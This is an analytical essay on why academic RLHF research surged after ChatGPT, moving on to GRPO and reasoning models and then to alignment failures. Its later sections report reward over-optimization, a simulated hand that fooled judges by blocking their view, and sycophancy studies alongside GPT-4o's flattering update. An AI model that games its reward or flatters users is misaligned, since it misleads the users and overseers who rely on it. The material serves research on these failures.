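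There is less evidence about jobs for university researchers. Seven of the 19 people in the oral history worked at companies when Quanta published it, and two of those seven were also professors. Sam Bowman had left New York University for Anthropic. Julian Michael, a doctoral student when BERT came out, was running a Scale AI laboratory working on safety, evaluation and alignment. These careers show that companies wanted language researchers, but not that students chose RLHF to get hired. It would be more informative to compare pay and job advertisements for RLHF specialists with those for other language researchers, but the interviews and surveys discussed here don't include that data.

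### Grants and computing

Company grants came too late to start the academic wave. In the best-documented program, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, offered $10 million. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience of alignment research, according to the announcement as reproduced in the University of Nairobi's *Super alignment Fast Grants*.

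The $75,000 was a lot of money for one student. At the price Microsoft reported for DeepSpeed-Chat, it would pay for about 250 runs of reinforcement learning on a model with 13 billion parameters. But the deadline was 18 February 2024, according to Northwestern University's *OpenAI* notice, and the rise in preprints on human feedback was already visible five months earlier. Even if every grant had been the smallest size, the program could have funded only 100.

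The grants were also meant for research on what might come after RLHF. According to the notice, techniques that rely on human supervision might no longer be enough for AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI provided only part of the money. A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* says that at least half came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organization.

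Such programs have since become common. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) also lists student and fellowship programs at Google, and grants, residencies and academic partnerships at Microsoft and Meta. These programs may help keep academics working on subjects that interest companies, but they can't explain why so many began working on human feedback in 2023.

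Public funders have changed the direction of language research before. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers. Some recalled that DARPA, the US military's research agency, once gave money without asking for particular results. One said that after Anthony Tether became director in 2001, DARPA wanted measurements every year. Researchers then put more effort into raising scores on standard tests. None of the interviews or surveys discussed here links RLHF to a similar change in public funding.

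The closest evidence comes from software engineering, a neighboring field that ChatGPT also affected. *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering Research Landscape* (Trinkenreich, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 457 researchers. Among those who used generative AI in their research, 58% felt pressure to link their work to it or to collaborate with AI researchers. One wrote that "in the project proposal, you MUST mention something about GenAI; otherwise, you're irrelevant".

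The question combined three motives: staying relevant, making progress in the field and securing funding, so the 58% doesn't measure how many felt pressure from funders. It also leaves out people who didn't use generative AI in their research, who may have felt less pressure or resisted it. But *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) does find a change in the field's output. It compares the papers at three leading software engineering conferences in 2018–2022 with those in 2023–2025, and attributes 93% of the growth in yearly output to AI. At one of the three, the number of papers on other subjects fell by more than the number on AI rose.

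### Reviewers, workshops and prizes

Reviewers can steer research without funding it, because academics need publications to get jobs and grants. One person Gururaja and colleagues interviewed said that anyone who tried to break with the dominant approach would get bad reviews, "and that's fatal these days". Others complained that reviewers were now mostly junior and didn't know the older work. These interviews were held between November 2022 and May 2023, so hindsight affected them less than it did Quanta's.

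Most interviewees didn't object to peer review in principle, and complaints about bad reviews were much less common than concern about the field's rapid growth. The researchers interviewed only people with at least three publications, nearly all at Western institutions, so they missed many newcomers who joined in 2023.

Workshops and prizes probably helped the subject grow once academics were working on it. ICML held a workshop on preference-based learning in July 2023, and that December NeurIPS made DPO a runner-up for its outstanding paper award. The award can't explain why work on DPO began, but it may have encouraged others to write similar papers. Most of the DPO variants that Li tested appeared the following year, though many might have appeared without the award.

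A broader survey of AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) received 475 responses, about two thirds of them from academics. In the report's chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, 74% of respondents agreed that hype drives the directions of AI research.

Only 36% of the people in the survey chose to answer the questions on this theme, so the 74% represents about 127 people, or roughly a quarter of everyone surveyed. The question also asked how the gap between perception and reality was hindering research, which assumes that it was. The answers show that many researchers blame hype for what their field studies, but they don't show how many changed their own work because of it.

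### Earlier bandwagons

Academics have also followed fashions unrelated to any famous product. The people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed described a recurring cycle. After an important paper, researchers rush to apply its method to every task they can think of. When the easy projects run out, they study the method's flaws and look for alternatives. The interviewees gave the first stage names such as "following the bandwagon", and most had a low opinion of it, but one joked that his own papers of this kind were his most cited.

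BERT started one of these rushes. Google released it as open-source software in 2018, and it soon broke records on many language tests. Anna Rogers, now at the IT University of Copenhagen, told Quanta that her research group decided it would have to work on BERT "because that's what's trending". By 2021, according to Gururaja and colleagues, 47% of the papers in the main archive of language research cited it. Few people outside the field had heard of BERT, so good results and open-source software can be enough to attract many researchers.

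GPT-3 had a different reception in 2020. Callison-Burch tried it on tasks from his former students' dissertations and thought he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. But Bowman says researchers in the field frowned on papers mainly about GPT-3, because it was a private system that they had to pay to use. Rogers calls such work "product testing for free".

ChatGPT was private too, but by December 2023 it had become normal to study such systems. Dugan remembers seeing nothing but work on prompting and evaluating language models at that year's EMNLP. ChatGPT's fame plausibly explains why researchers overcame their earlier reluctance, but ChatGPT was also free to use and better than the original GPT-3.

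Companies already had a lot of influence before ChatGPT. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed language researchers in May and June 2022 for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* Among the 327 who had recently published at least two papers at the main venues, 74% agreed that private firms had too much influence over the field's direction, including 82% of academics and 58% of people in industry. Of all respondents, 82% expected companies to produce the most-cited papers of the next ten years.

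The survey reached only about 5% of the researchers who qualified, and 58% of its respondents were in the United States, so these percentages are rough. But academics clearly knew before ChatGPT that companies led the field. If corporate influence alone had been enough, more academics should have taken up RLHF in 2020, or at least in early 2022. The commercial explanation works only if it refers to something that changed around the end of 2022, such as public attention or what employers wanted.

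### Popularity as a scientific reason

Researchers can also have good scientific reasons to study a popular product. If a training method makes a model sound confident when it is wrong, that flaw matters more when millions of people use the model than when only a few developers do. In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI listed faults that it attributed partly to the model's training. A researcher who decided to study RLHF after reading that post would have had a scientific reason to follow a commercial success.

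Many of the scientific questions were also older than ChatGPT. Saphra and colleagues point out that machine translation researchers had spent years trying to judge text reliably. In competitions between translation systems, human comparisons often failed to produce a consistent order. For example, people might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Bradley–Terry formula can't represent such a loop because it gives each response a single score.

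Translation researchers had also worried that systems favored fluency over accuracy, and later studies found that people judging text do too. Disagreement between judges had also been a problem for years. These problems matter more in RLHF because the judgments shape the system's behavior rather than just measuring it.

If academics were mainly responding to ChatGPT's effects on people, more of them should have studied those effects. In the preprints that Movva and colleagues collected, the share on the societal implications of language models did rise, from 0.9% to 3.2% in 2023. But the share on biases and harms barely changed, and papers applying ChatGPT and similar models to tasks increased much more. Within preference learning, work on variants of DPO did little to explain how ChatGPT affects its users.

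It's risky to infer academics' motives from their topics, though. They couldn't examine ChatGPT's reward model or training data, so even those who cared most about its faults often had to study a small open model instead. Their papers could look just like those of people who wanted a quick publication on a fashionable subject.

### How to separate fame from proof

ChatGPT was both a famous product and a demonstration of reinforcement learning from human feedback, so its fame and the evidence for the method arrived together. When it came out, OpenAI had released text-davinci-003, the model it had trained with PPO, to customers only a few days earlier, and NeurIPS 2022, the conference that had accepted the InstructGPT paper, was under way. A researcher impressed by ChatGPT might not know whether the technical result or the product had been more persuasive.

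The best way to test whether good results or a famous product attracted academics would be to look at a field that had only the good results. Robotics comes closest. Academics built on OpenAI's 2017 experiments with simulated robots, but no robot trained on human preferences has become widely known. If good results were enough, preference learning for robots should have grown strongly between 2017 and 2022. If academics needed a famous product, it should have stayed small while work on language grew rapidly.

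However, robotics has not stayed separate from language. Movva and colleagues ranked 12 areas of computer science by how much the share of papers about language models grew in 2023, and robotics came second, behind research on computers and society. Robotics researchers were evidently paying attention to the same products as everyone else. A fair count would have to exclude papers that used language models, and nobody seems to have done such a count.

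Even that count could be hard to interpret. If work on preference learning for robots grew quickly in 2023, ChatGPT might have made the idea fashionable across fields. If it didn't, the reason might be that robots are expensive and clips of them are tedious to judge. Strong growth before ChatGPT would be the clearest result, because its fame could not have caused that growth.

Grant applications, thesis proposals and applications to doctoral programs from 2022 would help too, because they are dated and were written by people who didn't know that ChatGPT was coming. If many of those written between January and November 2022 proposed work on RLHF, academics were already responding to the published results. If hardly any did, and RLHF became common in those written the following spring, the commercial explanation would be much stronger than interviews alone can make it.

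## What the order of events shows, and a comparison with reasoning models

The dates of the main events rule out some, but not all, explanations for the surge in academic research. Two newer counts extend the record beyond 2023. *Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracks the subjects of preprints popular on Hugging Face. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) counts preprints on reinforcement learning with language models from January 2025 to June 2026.

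| Year | Results and methods | Open data, software and models | Products | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Robots and Atari games (June) | | | 138 conference papers on reinforcement learning of any kind |
| 2019 | Style and summaries with GPT-2 (September) | OpenAI's code and judgments (September) | | |
| 2020 | Better summaries (September) | TRL (March), OpenAI's summary comparisons (September) | GPT-3 (June) | 34 conference papers on AI safety |
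| 2022 | InstructGPT (January), Anthropic's assistant (April), Sparrow (September) | Anthropic's comparisons (April) | ChatGPT (November) | About one preprint a month on human feedback, averaged over 2018–2022 |
| 2023 | DPO and LIMA (May), Llama 2 (July), Zephyr (October) | LLaMA (February), Llama 2 (July), UltraFeedback (October) | ChatGPT passes 30 million users | More than 20 preprints a month on human feedback, January to August |
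| 2024 | GRPO (February) | Tülu 3 (November) | o1 (September) | RLHF in about 25% of popular preprints on reinforcement learning, mid-year |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (January) | DeepSeek-R1's weights (January) | DeepSeek-R1 (January) | GRPO in about 65% of popular preprints on reinforcement learning, early in the year; 72 preprints with new general methods, January to March |
| 2026 | | | | 386 preprints with new general methods, January to March |

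The last column mixes different kinds of count, so it shows when interest rose better than it shows by how much.

### What each view predicts

| View | When interest should rise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Results | After the robots of 2017 and the summaries of 2020 | Fails for language models, where university work stayed small |
| Results | During 2022, after InstructGPT | Unknown, because the counts don't separate 2022 from earlier years |
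| Open inputs | After the releases of 2019 and 2020 | Fails |
| Open inputs | After LLaMA in February 2023 | Holds, but ChatGPT had come out three months earlier |
| Commercial success | Little before December 2022, then a sharp rise | Holds, unless much of the rise came in 2022 |

The order of events fits the commercial view best, but this test is biased toward that view because ChatGPT came out after most of the other possible causes. A delayed response to any of them would also appear after ChatGPT. InstructGPT, for example, came out only ten months earlier, and many academic projects take about that long. If a student read about InstructGPT in February 2022, started work that summer and posted a preprint the following spring, the preprint would look like a response to ChatGPT in these counts.

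Monthly counts of preprints on human feedback in early 2023 would help separate InstructGPT's influence from ChatGPT's, but Movva and colleagues don't give them. Many preprints in January and February would point to InstructGPT, while a rise that came mostly later would point to ChatGPT.

Lambert writes in the preface to his Manning textbook that RLHF "burst onto the scene following the release of ChatGPT". But in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he recalls that many companies doubted they needed the method. The doubt lasted especially among open groups, which could not afford $100,000 to $1 million for data. So ChatGPT may have made people curious about RLHF well before they were convinced by it.

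The early history of DPO is a smaller test of whether publishing a method is enough to get it adopted. The Stanford team described DPO in May 2023, but Lambert says that no clearly influential model used it until the autumn. The breakthrough depended on finding a lower learning rate (the setting that controls how much each training step changes the model). Zephyr then showed that DPO could produce a good assistant, and others followed. Lambert has a stake in this story, since he helped build Zephyr and says that Chris Manning, one of DPO's inventors, thanked him for "saving DPO". This suggests that a convincing result mattered more than a public method. However, Zephyr also depended on the Mistral 7B model and the UltraFeedback dataset, which had only just come out, so the better results arrived at the same time as better inputs.

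### GRPO and rewards that a program can check

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, set off a second wave of research. They are a useful comparison because the method, the famous product and the open model came out months apart.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the algorithm behind much of this work, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), that February. Instead of training a value model, as PPO does, GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each one with the rest:

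A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and A_i is its advantage. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. As in PPO, a limit keeps each update small.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program might set the reward by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or by running code on test cases. Suppose a model answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has about −0.58. The rarer outcome always has the larger effect, so if the model gets seven of the eight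 right, each right answer has an advantage of only 0.38 and the single wrong one has −2.65.

If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. A common remedy, called dynamic sampling, is to discard such problems and sample others. Pan found it in six of seven leading open-source packages for training language models with reinforcement learning.

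GRPO also uses less memory than PPO because it leaves out the value model. With 7-billion-parameter networks, this reduces the total from 196 gigabytes to 112, by the same rough estimate. If a program replaces the reward model, the total falls to 98, the same as for DPO. But GRPO still has to generate new answers throughout training, which DPO avoids.

DeepSeek's first experiment with GRPO still used a learned reward model. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. This improvement was solid but much smaller than the gains that came a year later.

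### Four months without a recipe

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). On the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI credited large-scale reinforcement learning but did not publish the algorithm, the rewards or the data. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

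Until DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, researchers had a striking result and a famous product, but no published method for reproducing either. If they needed open inputs to begin, we would expect them to have waited until then.

Some researchers began at once. *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the first 26 days of an attempt by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, New York University and elsewhere. They had to guess how o1 worked. Their main idea was to train a model on solutions that included wrong turns and corrections as well as the direct route to the answer. With 327 such examples, their model scored about eight percentage points higher on MATH problems than one trained on direct solutions. They considered this training method the most important part of o1's technology that they had worked out.

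By late November, the same group was describing a worldwide race. In the second part of *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) cite six claims of success, at least three of them from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek. They also show how easy it was to take a shortcut. They trained an open model with 72 billion parameters on tens of thousands of solutions generated by OpenAI's o1 models. It solved 13 of 30 AIME problems, one more than the preview version of o1 but eight fewer than the smaller o1-mini. They say many other teams were taking this shortcut without admitting it.

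The race shows that researchers can start work on a method before anyone has published it. But paid access to o1 gave them training data, so the race doesn't show that they needed nothing from OpenAI. Both accounts also come from one group, which was taking part in the race. Nobody seems to have counted how many other academics joined before January.

The Allen Institute's *Tülu 3*, which came out in the same months, gave RLVR its name and was, by contrast, fully open but never famous outside the field. DeepSeek-R1 appeared only two months later, too soon to tell how many researchers Tülu 3 would have attracted by itself.

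### DeepSeek-R1 and the change of method

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, directly from a pretrained model, without examples of reasoning to imitate. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and DeepSeek used rules to check whether they were correct and in the right format. R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. By the end of training, it had written about 5.3 million answers, far more than a company could have paid people to judge.

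R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added several more training stages to make R1. It released the weights of both models and of several smaller ones. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, say the release had widespread social impact and excited researchers. But DeepSeek kept the training data and some settings private, so people who wanted to repeat the work had to come up with their own.

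R1's openness changed what outside researchers tried, because anyone could now read a leading model's reasoning and train another model on it. Zhang and colleagues list eight datasets that they built for this purpose, ranging from 817 to 1.4 million examples. Most of the reasoning in them came from R1. One project, Light-R1, used about 76,000 mathematics examples to train a 32-billion-parameter model that scored 73.0% on the AIME. DeepSeek's own model of that size had scored 72.6% after training on 800,000 examples from many subjects.

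The preprints that Du and colleagues collected show the change most clearly. In mid-2024, RLHF appeared in about 25% of the preprints on reinforcement learning. By early 2025, GRPO appeared in about 65% of them. By mid-2025, reinforcement learning had become the most common subject in the whole collection.

These percentages have several limits:

- The collection covers only the 2–3% of new preprints that people selected for a page on Hugging Face. Many of the page's users work with open models, so they may have been especially interested in R1.
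- It starts in May 2023, which is too late to show how quickly RLHF rose after ChatGPT.
- A language model, Google's Gemini, chose four to six keywords for each paper. It may have labelled some papers on preference learning "DPO" and not "RLHF".
- The numbers are small. Over the whole period, the collection has about 36 papers a month on reinforcement learning, and at that rate 25% would be only nine papers.

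The comparison is also uneven, because GRPO is an algorithm and RLHF is a way of getting rewards. A researcher can use GRPO with a model of human preferences, and DeepSeek did so in the last stage of R1's training. The figures show that researchers quickly took up an algorithm associated with R1, but they don't show exactly how many stopped working on preferences.

Other counts suggest that the growth was real. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) covers 2 papers from 2023, 8 from 2024 and 109 from 2025, although surveys usually favor recent work. Pan found 72 preprints proposing a general new method in the first quarter of 2025 and 386 a year later. Pan's collection begins in January 2025, the month of R1's release, so it can't show whether growth had already sped up after o1.

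Of the 1,598 general methods that Pan found, only 37, or 2.3%, had made it into any of the seven software packages. Releasing code seems to have made no difference, since 44% of the papers whose methods were included had done so, the same share as among the other papers. But in a sample from 2025, 41% of the included papers had trained a model with at least 30 billion parameters, compared with 10% of the others. Researchers with small budgets could easily join the second wave, but they had less chance of influencing practice.

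### What the second case adds

Seven episodes can be compared, beginning with the release of BERT:

| Episode | Results | Open inputs | Public fame | Rush of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 2018 | Striking | Yes | No | Yes |
| RLHF for summaries, 2020 | Strong on one task | Partly | No | No |
| InstructGPT, January 2022 | Strong on many tasks | Method only | No | Unknown |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Striking | Few | Yes | Yes |
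| GRPO, February 2024 | Modest | Yes | No | None visible |
| o1, September 2024 | Striking | No | Yes | Yes, though nobody has measured its size |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Striking | Mostly | Yes | Yes |

Every rush in the table followed a striking result. BERT started one without being known to the general public, and o1 started one without a published method, so neither fame nor openness is necessary. The table supports the results view more strongly than the history of RLHF alone does.

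The pattern is suggestive at best, because there are only seven episodes and a single wrong entry could change it. It is also easier to call a result striking once everyone has reacted to it. BERT was famous among researchers as well, which may matter more than public fame. The most useful row is InstructGPT, which had strong results without public fame. That row is incomplete because ChatGPT came out before anyone could see how many academics InstructGPT would attract.

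DeepSeek-R1 can't settle the matter because it combined excellent results, open weights and enormous publicity. Image generation can't settle it either, for a similar reason. Khanbayov and Kurban found about 128 conference papers on diffusion models, the main technique for generating images, in 2022, 757 in 2023 and 2,101 in 2025. But Stable Diffusion, the best-known open diffusion model, was also impressive, free to download and famous.

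The second wave was also easier to join than the first. A laboratory can get rewards from a set of mathematics problems with known answers, so it doesn't need to hire labellers. Many researchers had learned reinforcement learning by working on RLHF, and they could use the same software. TRL, for example, had supported PPO for years before it supported GRPO. The quick response to R1 may therefore be partly a result of the earlier wave, and not an independent example of the same causes.

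### Preference learning in 2026

Preference learning is now one of several stages of post-training. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it mainly shapes a model's style and other qualities that are hard to specify, and improves its abilities a little, while supervised fine-tuning and RLVR produce the other changes. Lambert writes that most innovation in post-training has moved to RLVR and reasoning.

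R1 shows that the preference stage can be small. Its final round of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 because it found that longer training against a reward model could lead the policy to exploit that model's mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* adds that preference rewards became practical only after the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust. DeepSeek trained the reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses, less than 5% as many comparisons as Meta had collected for Llama 2. Another DeepSeek model judged the pairs, so even this stage involved little direct human feedback.

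DeepSeek kept the stage because R1-Zero, which had trained only on problems with checkable answers, was weaker at writing and open-ended questions. A program can't check qualities such as the tone of a condolence letter. OpenAI saw something similar with o1. People strongly preferred its preview version to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some language tasks.

Companies also use preference learning to give their assistants a particular character and fit them to their products. In universities, work on preferences has become a smaller part of a much larger field, but it has not disappeared. Xue and colleagues found more than 200 conference papers on preference alignment in 2025, the same year GRPO became the dominant method in popular preprints. Some of that work had probably begun before R1 came out, so the conferences of 2026 and 2027 will better show how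 many researchers have stayed with the subject.

The compute needed for the newer work may keep some of them there. Reinforcement learning for R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of what DeepSeek had used for pretraining. For InstructGPT, the share was under 2%. According to Lambert, a single experiment on how reinforcement learning scales can now take between 10,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours. A typical DPO run for Zephyr took no more than 64.

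## Whether academics took up the alignment problem or only the method

OpenAI's safety team wanted RLHF as a first step towards supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily judge. Researchers can improve the method without getting closer to that goal, because people can judge most of what they ask a chatbot for, such as an email or a summary.

Christiano drew this distinction himself. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he defended his own work on RLHF but rejected "a vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment. He wrote that improving or studying RLHF isn't automatically alignment research, and that each project needs an argument that it helps with an important failure. Four kinds of work particularly interested him:

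- making systems reliable when developers can't train them on realistic examples, or when even very rare failures would be unacceptable
- getting correct answers on subjects where people can't easily judge the results and nothing else provides feedback
- fixing cases where a model seems to know something it isn't telling people, or to know what they want and do something else
- creating small laboratory versions of failures that could eventually be catastrophic, such as a system that behaves well only until it has a chance to take control

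### How much of the academic wave had this aim

Nobody seems to have sorted the academic papers by aim, but the tests used suggest that most researchers wanted better chat responses. Much of the work on DPO variants relied on tests like AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which measure whether a person or a language model likes an answer. These tests can't show whether a method would still work if the judge didn't know enough to assess the answers.

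Christiano's plans included AI systems that would help people evaluate other systems, so that people could judge work beyond their own ability. The use of AI judges looks closer to these plans, but in UltraFeedback, GPT-4 mostly replaced people on tasks they could have judged themselves.

A sizeable minority of academics did work on safety, but even some of the papers that Silva and Oduro classed as alignment training probably don't fit Christiano's list. For example, teaching a chatbot not to write scam messages is safety work, but anyone can see whether the chatbot has refused.

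### Finding failures by studying a deployed method

Work on chat responses could still serve the larger aim if it revealed how RLHF goes wrong. Christiano thought people would learn more from building and studying a system than from arguing in advance about how it would fail.

One objection is that RLHF hides problems, because it trains models to avoid behavior that looks bad, and some harmful behavior looks fine. Christiano replied that researchers could still train models without RLHF, or train them on a weak judge's feedback and have a stronger judge check the results. He also thought RLHF made it easier to produce realistic examples of systems misleading their judges.

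*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a review by Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), reported that by 2023 little public work had looked systematically for the method's failures. Of the review's 32 authors, 29 gave a university affiliation, and none gave a company that sold chatbots. The 32 included Jérémy Scheurer and Anca Dragan, who had both worked on human feedback before ChatGPT.

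The review describes 23 problems. It separates those that better RLHF could solve from fundamental ones, which would require a different method or other safeguards:

| Source of the problem | Fixable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6 | 4 |
| Reward model | 1 | 4 |
| Policy | 4 | 2 |
| Training the reward model and policy together | 2 | 0 |

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between fixable and fundamental problems is not sharp. They consider it fixable that judges may not see enough. When people judged a simulated robotic hand from two-dimensional images, the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of grasping the object. People also make mistakes when they have all the information, which Casper and colleagues consider a fundamental problem. In one experiment, people evaluating summaries missed more than half of the critical errors,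 although they had unlimited time.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose one kind of answer is always worth 1 to a judge. Another is worth 10, but the judge recognizes its value only 40% of the time and otherwise thinks it worthless. The judge's estimates of the second kind still average 4, but it loses 60% of comparisons, so training favors the first.

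### Measuring over-optimization

Another fundamental problem on the list is over-optimization, which OpenAI had seen in its 2020 work on summaries. Measuring it precisely would have taken too many human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton, all at OpenAI, used a reward model in place of human judges in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and used it to label 100,000 comparisons. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimized language models against the smaller reward models.

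The true score first rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the results, one for generating n responses and keeping the one with the highest reward (best-of-n) and one for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: true score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. α reflects how quickly the true score rises at first, and β reflects how much the reward model's mistakes lower it.

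If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, best-of-n would do best at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. The improvement would disappear entirely at d = 5, which takes about 200 billion responses. Reinforcement learning can reach d = 5 much more easily. The KL divergence at that point is 25, and OpenAI's most extreme summarization policy had reached 250.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, then tested it with up to 60,000, and its predictions held. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than guessing.

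The KL penalty did no better than stopping training earlier, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings. They also noted that people may choose answers that only appear to be what they want, a second source of error that their experiment left out. Christiano's concern about work that people can't judge is mainly about this second kind of error.

Academics extended the research to DPO. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Stanford, the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether doing without a separate reward model avoids overoptimization. Rafailov had also led the original DPO paper. His co-authors on the 2024 paper included W. Bradley Knox, who had built TAMER in 2008.

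The team trained models of three sizes on OpenAI's summary comparisons, using DPO, IPO and a third loss, each with seven strengths of KL penalty. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell with all three losses. The decline was worst in the smallest models, and milder with IPO than with the other two losses. With a weak penalty, models were often at their best after training on only a quarter of the data. OpenAI's formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, although DPO uses no reinforcement learning.

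Gao and colleagues had not found a clear rule for how the amount of preference data affects the result. Three researchers at MIT proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026):

improvement is roughly proportional to √(the smaller of log M and K)

Once the KL divergence that training allows (K) exceeds roughly the log of the number of comparisons (M), further training adds nothing and risks over-optimization. More data raises this limit very slowly. Going from 50,000 comparisons to 100,000 would raise the achievable improvement by only about 3%, and raising it by 41% would take 2.5 billion comparisons. If the rule holds for human judges, collecting more comparisons of the same kind is a poor solution.

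Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97–99% of the variation in their results. They used only open models, including a judge with 70 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of OpenAI's in 2022. Universities could now study this failure without a company's private reward model, but the judge in the experiment was still a model, not a person.

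### Sycophancy, from the laboratory to ChatGPT

A reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly could still teach a language model to flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an early study of its causes, came mainly from researchers at the company Anthropic, and the team had links to the universities of Oxford and Sussex.

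"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user doubted an answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 chat model fell by up to 27%.

The team tested whether human judgments encouraged this by having GPT-4 label how the two responses differed in each of 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which response people chose, though no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. People also tended to choose the more truthful response.

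Sharma and colleagues then wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 gave a higher score to a persuasive answer that agreed with the user than to a brief correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the error usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The judges knew too little to recognize the right answer, which is a small version of the problem Christiano had in mind.

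Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so RLHF was not the only cause, and earlier training had probably contributed. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning, but not all.

The problem appeared in a product eighteen months later, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

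OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early explanation of the sycophancy. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before release, standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

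Casper and colleagues had warned of this pattern in 2023. If developers use human approval both to train a system and to test it, the test is likely to miss the same problems that the training missed.

The episode partly supports the case for studying deployed methods, because researchers had described sycophancy well before it caused trouble in ChatGPT. OpenAI had also discussed the risk, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy, so the research did not prevent the failure.

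A newer study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that human comparisons are a weaker cause of sycophancy than Sharma and colleagues' results might imply. The study comes from Meta, although one of its authors, Claudia Shi, had helped write Casper and colleagues' review while at Columbia University. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues point out that agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. They used a language model to grade how far responses agreed with users and whether the users' claims were valid. In one check, the model's verdicts matched those of most human graders in 92% of cases.

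The table shows how much more often the preferred response was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In Anthropic's data, agreement helped most where it was appropriate. The Chatbot Arena data is more worrying because voters strongly favored agreement with invalid moral claims. Like people who press the thumbs-up button in ChatGPT, those voters are users judging answers to their own questions. Community Alignment, which used annotators from five countries to study diverse values, showed almost no overall preference for agreement. How a developer collects comparisons therefore matters a great deal. Even appropriate agreement could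 cause trouble if a reward model learned to reward agreement in general.

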